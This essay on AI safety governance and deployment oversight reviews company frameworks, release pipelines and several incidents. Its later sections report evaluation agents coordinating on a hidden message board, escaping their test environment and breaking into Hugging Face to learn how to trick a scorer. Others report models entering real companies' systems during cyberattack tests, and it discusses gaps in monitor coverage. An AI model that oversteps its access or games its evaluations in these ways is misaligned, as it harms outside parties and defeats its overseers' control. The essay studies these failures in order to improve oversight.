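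Stone's explanation is possible. People who approve a 200-page document often read their own part and trust colleagues to read the rest. A lawyer might check the passages on medical advice while an engineer checks whether the rules are clear enough for contractors to apply. But the document also set a limit on how chatbots could describe children under 13, which suggests that somebody had considered what to allow and made a terrible choice.

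The Reuters report is evidence that several approvals can be worth less than one careful one, but it doesn't show that anyone at Meta weighed these permissions against user numbers. In guidelines like these, each permission that affects children should have a named author who has written down the reason for it. It would be difficult to write down a reason for letting a chatbot talk romantically with a child.

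### Anthropic's promise to pause

Google's fairness score was internal, so the company could change it without telling anyone outside. Published safety frameworks are meant to be harder to change under pressure. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, the change was at least public.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer quotes the original 2023 policy as saying that it "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures. The 2025 commitment was not quite absolute, because if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would reduce the risk to acceptable levels by other means until it could.

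Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to delay "highly capable" models only under conditions that depend on competitors. These are roughly models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead, it will delay such a model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. The policy promises no delay in a close race with a careless competitor, when a company would feel the most pressure to hurry.

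Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for very capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The policy adds that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and those that paused lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported, and a board member preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

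Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3 was the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One critic, thezvi, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself.

Anthropic is right that one company's pause doesn't make the world safe if its rivals carry on. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, no company's threshold will stop development. The argument also assumes that a pause wouldn't influence rivals or governments, which is hard to know before anyone has tried it. And Anthropic judges for itself whether it is still ahead, when it would be convenient to conclude that it isn't.

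The new policy has some protection against this. If a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also has to describe the risk in absolute terms, even if it believes its own contribution is small. According to Anthropic, an April update let the Trust request outside reviews of these reports. Another update that month clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it wants. That freedom is of limited use to a safety team because it doesn't oblige management to pause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, kept the same reasoning about competitors.

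### OpenAI's clause on riskier rivals

OpenAI had earlier changed its safety rules to account for its rivals' conduct. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, based deployment decisions only on the model's own risk, which had to be "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's reason is that such a release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve.

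The public announcement is a useful condition because it would let outsiders challenge the decision. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival still allows a large drop in safeguards. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, if OpenAI's safeguards are at 8 and the rival's are at 2, OpenAI could go down to 3 and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk might prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI decides whether its own release meets that condition.

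### Writing the criteria before the tests

A bad result is harder to explain away if the company has decided in advance which results would stop a launch. Sycophancy is easier to measure than OpenAI's choice in April 2025 suggests. Anthropic developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

A simple version would use 400 messages in which a user describes a bad plan and asks for an opinion. Suppose the current model endorses 80 of the plans (20 per cent) and the new one endorses 140 (35 per cent). If the two were equally sycophantic, chance would typically produce a gap of about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 15 is very unlikely to be an accident. People at the launch meeting can then consider a measured difference alongside the return rate, instead of only the testers' feeling that something is off.

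The limit should be a fixed number rather than the previous version's score. If each new model could be slightly worse than the last, the models could slowly decline over several updates, and at OpenAI the previous version was already too sycophantic. If the company decides that a model may endorse at most 40 of the 400 plans, both versions fail, and the company has to say openly whether it will accept those failures.

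Criteria written in advance have drawbacks. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in the policy, because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Its rule requiring full assessments every three months had also led teams to test more often instead of better. Even with a good threshold, test results may be inconclusive. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before the longer laboratory studies ended.

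These are good reasons to write criteria for each launch instead of keeping the same ones for years. The safety and product teams can agree on the tests, the limits and how to treat unclear results a few weeks before testing starts. They can still change the criteria after seeing the results, but the company should treat that as an override and record who made the change and why.

### Making someone answer the testers

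No list of criteria will cover everything, and OpenAI's testers noticed a fault for which the company had no test. Their objection needed an answer from one named manager. A tester could write a short note describing what she saw, with a few examples from her conversations and a guess about who might be harmed. Before the launch, the manager would have to order a test, have the model changed, or explain in writing why the launch should go ahead. In April 2025, a manager who read ten fawning conversations might have asked for the test with 400 bad plans.

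Handling testers' objections takes time. If they raise five per launch and each one takes two people a day, the company spends ten person-days on objections, most of which will come to nothing. Testers may also object to a change of style because they liked the old one. The company can keep the work manageable by giving only a small group of experienced testers the right to a formal answer and by asking them for examples.

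It should also record what happened after each objection. If the testers objected to ten updates over two years and three of those later caused harm, the chance of harm the next time they object is roughly 30 per cent. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the record won't show whether updates the company cancelled would have caused harm. But even a rough figure would have helped OpenAI's managers, who had to weigh a precise usage statistic against a feeling with no known track record.

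### Putting the burden of proof on the launch

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was dangerous. This is why serious releases should require a signature.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) put the burden of proof on those who wanted to go ahead. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a dangerous threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Under this rule, Anthropic put stronger safeguards in place as a precaution when the biological tests became ambiguous. It still released models, so an unclear result need not end a project. The company only has to prepare the safeguards early enough to avoid a long delay.

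The drawback is that a strict reading would stop every launch, because nobody can prove a model completely safe. Users would also go without improvements, such as GG's gains in science, while the company looked for harms that might not exist. The amount of proof should therefore depend on how bad the harm could be and whether the company could undo it. For a change in tone, a test such as the one with 400 plans and a small trial may be enough, if somebody watches for distress during the trial and can reverse the change the same day. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon needs much stronger evidence, because people would keep what they had learned from it even after the company withdrew it.

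A burden that the company can't meet will not last long under competition. Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because the old one might have required safeguards that no single company could build. Before adopting such a rule, a company should estimate how long the rule would have delayed its last few launches, and ask its executives whether they would have accepted the delay.

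## Building safety checks into automated deployment

Criteria and sign-offs only help with changes that reach a reviewer. At a large software company, most changes reach users through a deployment pipeline, a largely automated sequence that builds, tests and ships them, often many times a day. The company can make a safety check compulsory by setting the pipeline to block any change that hasn't been approved. Otherwise, an unreviewed change can reach millions of people within minutes.

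### From a proposed change to a rollback

An engineer, or increasingly an AI agent (a model that works through a task with software tools), proposes a change. This is usually a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can read before it joins the shared code. Automatic tests run, and if the change passes, a colleague approves it and the pipeline builds a new version. The new version goes to perhaps 1 per cent of users, then 10 per cent, then everyone. Monitoring software tracks errors and complaints, and if something goes wrong, an engineer or the software itself restores the previous version.

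A company can enforce part of the safety work at each step, but some of it always depends on a person.

| Step | What the pipeline can enforce | What still depends on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Change proposed | A risk label based on the files, settings and permissions the change touches | Describing honestly what the change is for |
| Automatic tests | No change ships if it fails a required safety test | Thinking of a test for a new kind of harm |
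| Approval | No change ships without a named reviewer's sign-off | Reading the change before signing |
| Gradual rollout | A minimum time at each stage | Choosing stages long enough for harm to appear |
| Monitoring | An alert, or an automatic stop, when a measurement passes a limit | Taking an unclear alert seriously |
| Rollback | The last approved version stays ready to run | Deciding to switch back, and helping anyone already harmed |

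To tie a sign-off to one exact version, the pipeline can calculate a fingerprint of the whole product, including the model, its standing instructions, its tools and its filter settings. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The reviewer approves that code, and a software lock stops the servers from running any version with a different code.

Gradual rollout catches common faults well but often misses rare ones. Suppose a new version gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000, and monitoring catches half of these responses. A trial with 200,000 conversations would contain about two such responses, and monitoring would catch one on average. But there is a 37 per cent chance that it would catch none, in which case the pipeline would release the version to everyone.

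### Emergency permissions and small changes

Most pipelines have an emergency permission that lets an engineer ship a change without the usual approval. A company needs one because if a model starts encouraging self-harm at three in the morning, an engineer has to fix it before a reviewer is awake. But an engineer who is late with a feature can use the same permission.

The company can reduce this risk by letting engineers freely switch a feature off or return to an approved version, since neither gives users anything new. Any other emergency change should need a second person and immediately alert the safety team. If no reviewer approves the change within a day, the pipeline should switch the affected feature off rather than restore the old version, which could bring back the fault that caused the emergency. The safety team should also count how often people use the emergency permission,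 because thirty uses a month would mean it has become an ordinary way to release changes.

Small changes usually skip review too, because reviewers could not otherwise keep up. But the number of edited lines is a bad measure of a change's effect, since one sentence in a model's instructions can alter every answer. The person proposing a change also has a reason to call it small. It is safer for the pipeline to classify changes by what they modify, and to send any edit to a filter, a permission or a model's instructions to a reviewer, however short it is.

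Some risky changes will still get the wrong label, so spot checks are as useful here as for simple launches. If 200 small changes go through in a month and ten should have had a review, checking 20 at random gives about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of those ten.

Meta has tried to deal with the number of reviews by automating them. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its product risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would rely on human experts for new or complex issues. But according to NPR, the documents showed it was also considering automating reviews in areas such as AI safety and risks to young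 people. That October Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff it had moved from manual reviews to a more automated process.

Meta's defence is reasonable but incomplete. Software applies the same rules to every product, and experts who no longer read routine forms have more time for difficult ones. The weak point is the questionnaire, because the people who fill it in want to launch their product, and a new kind of risk may look ordinary on a form written for known risks. Anyone judging such a system would want to know how many automated decisions people check afterwards and how often they overturn them.

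### Grok's instructions

Rules written for code can easily miss a model's system prompt. The prompt is ordinary text, and some companies keep it in a settings file that the servers read while running, so a change takes effect without a new build or any tests.

xAI did have a review process for prompts, but somebody got round it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions for the version of Grok, the company's chatbot, that replies to posts on X. Grok then repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had violated the company's policies. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented," it said, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s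 xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Nor did the statement explain how they got round the review. They might have used an emergency permission, edited the live prompt directly or approved their own change, and each of these would need a different repair. In any case, at least one person was technically able to skip the review. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, so the company had already had one warning that its rule needed a lock.

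xAI promised extra checks to ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. Newsday found that they told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Publishing prompts lets outsiders argue about such instructions, but it doesn't prevent a bad change, and it only helps if the published text is the text the servers are running.

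In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model. The update had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. This time xAI did not blame an employee for evading review. Either the new checks did not cover that software, or somebody reviewed the update and let it through.

A lock guarantees only that a review happens, so the pipeline also needs to test how the model behaves under its new instructions. Automatically asking the model a few hundred everyday questions before each prompt change goes live would probably have prevented the May incident, because Grok was mentioning South Africa in answers to unrelated questions.

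### More code than people can read

A real company has had much the same problem with code as the hypothetical safety team that faced 50 launches a week. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged into the shared code per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, as did the share that undid earlier changes (reverts).

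Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, even though those two lines stayed flat. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

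On these figures, the company now had 310 pull requests for every 100 it had before. People commented on about 65 of them, up from 39, so reviewers were doing more work. But about 245 got no human comment, up from 61, and about 99 got no human review at all, up from 11.

He and colleagues treat the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. They also warn that it misses many defects, and that a steady merge rate means little once review has become more lenient. The revert rate is an even weaker measure of safety. Engineers undo a change when they notice it has broken something. If a change removes a warning from a chatbot's medical answers, nothing crashes and users may prefer the new version, so nobody undoes it.

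The study doesn't show that the missing human reviews would have caught such a change either. The company was also unusual in not limiting its spending on AI coding tools, so its pull requests may have grown more than they will at most companies.

Reviewers still paid attention to AI-written code. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored drew about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, possibly because the tasks were narrower, but those from four of the five agents studied attracted more comments.

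The larger problem seems to be that people are paying less attention to all code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen for all types of pull request. AI-written pull requests were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a formal human review, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap.

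A company in this position should decide in advance which changes may skip human review, as He and colleagues recommend, and track which code people no longer read. Humans should still review changes to safety filters, model instructions, permissions and the monitoring itself, even if these are only a few per cent of all changes.

### A team of agents with and without a safety lead

AI agents now also work in teams that divide up a software project. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a team is as careful about safety as a single agent. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In each team, a project manager agent divided the job among eight coding agents running on the same model. The researchers ran each combination of model and team arrangement about 30 times.

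In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could meet both targets, so the result showed how the agents traded safety against money. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with the other two models.

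Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. The researchers had more success with a safety lead, a coding agent responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. They also tried a safety document, in which the project manager set out safety requirements for the whole program before dividing up the work. Averaged over the five models, the share of cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher with the lead than with an ordinary team, 15 points higher with the document, and 32 points higher with both.

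To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed missed patients and tried to fix the problem. Teams with a lead did these things more often, while teams with only the document tested no more than ordinary teams. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the lead's advantage shrank from 26 points to 6, while the document's advantage hardly changed.

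A likely explanation is that the document described what the finished program should achieve without making any agent responsible for running it. Each coding agent could finish its own part without testing the whole program. The lead had a reason to test it and the authority to fix the problems it found. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document helped in another way, by making the agents more cautious within their own parts.

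The explanation is less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the testing. It also poorly fits their second software task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. There, the lead alone gained less than 2 points, compared with 5 for the document and about 9 for both. All the models came from one developer, and an experiment with agents can't show how human teams behave. Still, a company whose agents build a product in pieces has good reason to put someone, preferably a person, in charge of testing the finished product.

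### The Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began during OpenAI's internal evaluations of its models' hacking ability. The models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the incident, the company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the incident happened. These evaluations also ran without many of the safeguards that customers get.

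One reasonable argument for removing the safeguards was that a test with the filters on partly measures the filters. That doesn't apply to monitors that only read the reasoning and alert a person, because they don't change the test result. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had complained about weak monitoring months earlier, so some executives may have known about the gap.

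Even without these monitors, people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the message board but decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage on 4 July, the security team opened an incident, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the affected system, and the evaluations then resumed.

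The break-in at Hugging Face peaked from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After another alert on 19 July, investigators identified OpenAI's agents as the source the next day.

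OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was. So they treated the outage as a security fault and repaired the damaged system, which was sensible given what they knew. But someone also needed to ask why the agents kept doing things they weren't supposed to do, and whether to pause the tests until there was an answer. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident primarily as a security issue and only later as a case of models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks.

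Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request and without payment. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 had joined the attack. The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI and on journalists' sources to learn what staff knew and why the monitors were off. OpenAI's account is fairly critical of the company, which makes the account more credible.

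By late August OpenAI required monitoring for all training and evaluations that included tool use by models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It was also writing clearer rules about who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. In June the evaluation had continued because nobody was convinced it had to stop. For the most severe alerts, the staff on call are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

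In October OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had already improved its monitoring of such behaviour using what it learned from the incident.

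In September, a model in training reached the live internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. In a separate three-week test, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's safety systems, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*.

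The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported that the monitors now cover every reinforcement learning training run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT‑6 Astra. For somewhat weaker models, they cover "most workloads". Before July, OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents, but the incident happened in tests that the monitors did not cover. Anyone judging the new system should therefore ask for a list of the exceptions and who approved each one.

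### Rules for the pipeline and their cost in speed

A person or an AI system that proposes a change should not also be able to approve it. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend this separation for models that act through tools, with software outside the model deciding whether to allow each action the model proposes. They would automate low-risk actions, have a person confirm medium-risk ones, and require independent verification for high-risk ones.

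The same grading works for a deployment pipeline. A company that ships 200 changes a week might have the 160 safest wait 20 minutes for automatic tests, 35 wait four hours for a reviewer, and the five riskiest wait two days for approval from outside the product team. The average wait would be just over two hours. Product managers would mostly complain about the two-day waits, which the company should be least willing to shorten.

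If the approval system breaks down, the pipeline should refuse new releases. If the system works 99.5 per cent of the time, this would block releases for about 3.6 hours a month. Rollbacks have to keep working during that time, or the safety check would keep users on a faulty version.

Stopping a run or a rollout should be easier than restarting it. Anyone on call should be able to stop one, while a restart should need approval from somebody who isn't responsible for the deadline. False alarms will cause some lost time. For example, a long training run might pause automatically whenever staff don't clear a severe alert within 30 minutes. If the run sets off ten false alerts of this kind a week and staff clear seven in time, the other three will pause it. At four hours per pause, the company loses 12 hours out of 168, or about 7 per cent of the week. Better monitors or more staff on call would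 reduce that loss.

Monitoring should be on by default for any run in which a model can use tools, including internal tests. A team that wants an exception should need written approval from a named person, with an end date. If monitoring uses 5 per cent of the computing power available for a 20-day run, the run takes about one day longer.

Finally, one person should be responsible for testing the finished product, with the authority to change or stop any part of it. This adds a step before each major release, and she will sometimes delay work that every other team considers finished. She also needs a deputy with the same authority. Otherwise releases will stall whenever she is ill, and engineers will start using the emergency permission to bypass her.

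## Keeping responsibility when contractors do the work

AI developers hire outside firms to test new models for dangerous abilities, rate their answers and moderate content. These firms bring skills and staff that the developer lacks, but their workers are further from the people who can act on a problem. A contractor who complains may lose the client. She usually knows little about the product beyond her own part, a confidentiality agreement limits whom she can tell, and she may never have met the person who decides whether to release it.

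### The night before the Challenger launch

The fullest record of such a failure comes from spaceflight. On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, causing the shuttle to break apart 73 seconds after launch and killing its seven crew members. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under a contract with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold would stiffen them. Six months before the launch, one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers in a memo that a failed joint could kill people.

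William Rogers's presidential commission, which reported in June 1986, reconstructed the evening before the launch. Freezing weather was forecast, and Thiokol held a telephone conference with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53 °F (12 °C), their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the data and asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

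Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their objections, then gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend launching. When the conference resumed, one of them read out the new recommendation, and nobody on the line objected.

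Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the recommendation and kept arguing for a delay. NASA's staff there told him the decision wasn't his concern. The top NASA officials who approved the launch never heard that Thiokol had first advised against it. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer".

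In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan concluded that people on both sides had followed the usual rules and still reached a terrible decision. She disputed the popular version of this story, in which managers knowingly gamble with lives while engineers look on. She pointed out that the Thiokol managers were engineers too, and that managers normally decided when engineers disagreed. NASA also expected anyone who objected to a launch to support the objection with data, and Thiokol's data looked weak because gas had got past the first seal on the coldest flight but also on one at 75 °F.

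The commission's analysis partly supports her. Thiokol's engineers had compared only the flights with damaged seals, which hid the effect of cold. All the launches below 61 °F had shown heat damage to the O-rings, compared with four of the 21 warmer ones. With the full flight history and an hour to study it, someone could have made a much stronger case that night.

The commission and Vaughan disagree about why the managers gave in, but both accounts show that a contractor's right to stop work gives little protection if its own managers can withdraw an objection without the client hearing from the person who raised it. Hardy's remark meant that Thiokol had a veto, which its managers gave up within an hour of hearing that their customer was unhappy. NASA's staff on the line had not heard the private discussion, so they could take the engineers' silence afterwards for agreement.

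### Boeing's delegated engineers

Aviation has a similar arrangement, except that the client is a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets selected employees of a manufacturer check on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. It does this because it has too few specialists to check everything itself and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft well. But while these employees act for the FAA, a manufacturer such as Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

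Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House of Representatives' transportation committee investigated, and its final report in September 2020 cited an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when the company was trying to get the MAX certified. Of the delegated staff who responded, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that several delegated employees did not tell the FAA about a simulator test they knew of, in which a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in the flight control software later involved in both crashes.

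The survey doesn't show that pressure changed any particular finding, and most respondents reported no pressure. But the 29 per cent is alarming, because a regulator that relies on these people to report problems may not hear from those who are afraid to speak up.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each delegated employee and assign advisers whom these employees can contact directly. It also allows fines for supervisors who interfere with their work. The act required a panel of experts to review the system, and in February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegated staff, which left fewer opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decided who would be furloughed. Many employees were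 also confused about which of the company's reporting systems to use.

The panel's findings suggest that letting someone report directly to the regulator is easier than removing her employer's power over her pay. An AI company that hires a testing firm has the same problem, because whoever signs the next contract can punish the firm for its last report without mentioning it.

### One testing firm and four AI developers

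AI developers hire Irregular, a security firm, to test whether new models can carry out cyberattacks. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real organisations' systems during tests in Irregular's environments. The models had instructions to attack invented companies on a supposedly closed network, but the network was connected to the internet.

Neither of the two companies was clearly responsible for the whole set-up. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its instructions told the model it had no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's test environment did. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding and said neither company had known about the open connection. It listed checks that would have helped, such as testing every possible connection beforehand and watching the logs live,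 but did not say whose job they had been. An engineer who saw both the instructions and the network settings could have noticed the contradiction.

On 23 July, prompted by the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for the problem. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, and it told Irregular on 27 July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular told all four developers in late July, but Anthropic's dates suggest that Anthropic told Irregular first. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's search therefore seems to have exposed a fault in the tests of three other clients.

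Anthropic's first search missed a January incident, which the company found in August while collecting records for outside investigators. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

| Developer | When its models entered real systems | How it found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and again from April | Its own searches in July and August | 30 July for three incidents, later for the fourth |
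| OpenAI | By late July | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | By late July | Irregular told it | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google | May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September, after a press report |

Anthropic's April incident went undetected for about three months, and the one in January for seven. The runs involved each lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a person alerted early could have stopped them. The UK government's AI Security Institute responded much faster in a separate test, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to OpenAI, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. However, the institute took six more days to tell OpenAI.

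Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gave the firm's explanation. Irregular's engineers had checked that an invented company's name didn't belong to a real one, but missed a little-known website. Tests for clients usually have to be finished within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring software also flags the attacks that the models are supposed to attempt, which makes the real problems hard to find.

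Reading a sample of the transcripts would probably have missed the problem. If one run in 10,000 went wrong, a reviewer who read 100 of them at random had a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. But the connection was presumably open in every run of the test, so one check before the first run could have found it. The short deadline may be why nobody made that check. Irregular did not say whether it had ever asked a client for more time.

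The two companies also describe the extent of the fault differently. Irregular traced it to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, though they may be counting differently. If Anthropic's description is right, the firm probably lacked a routine check, which is more serious than one badly chosen company name.

Outsiders had trouble learning how many clients the fault had affected. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the firm had declined to say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were involved. Irregular later said that it had already informed Google by then, and that it had timed its own report to follow its customers' statements out of respect for their processes. The silence is understandable, since a testing firm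 that names its clients without permission would lose them, but it let the companies with the most to lose from disclosure decide whether to disclose. Even the eventual report did not give the total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that Google saw no need to announce its incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. A Google vice president quoted in The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* said the model stopped by itself in all three cases. But by then it had entered three companies' systems, which the closed network should have prevented.

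The developers also differed in how much responsibility they took. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full retrospective. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic's attitude is more useful, whoever caused the fault, because a client that blames only its contractor has little reason to change its own checks.

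Constantin argues that a single misconfigured test environment is a supplier management problem, unlike four separate developers losing control of their models. That argument is fair about the open connection, but Anthropic later concluded that its models had also behaved recklessly.

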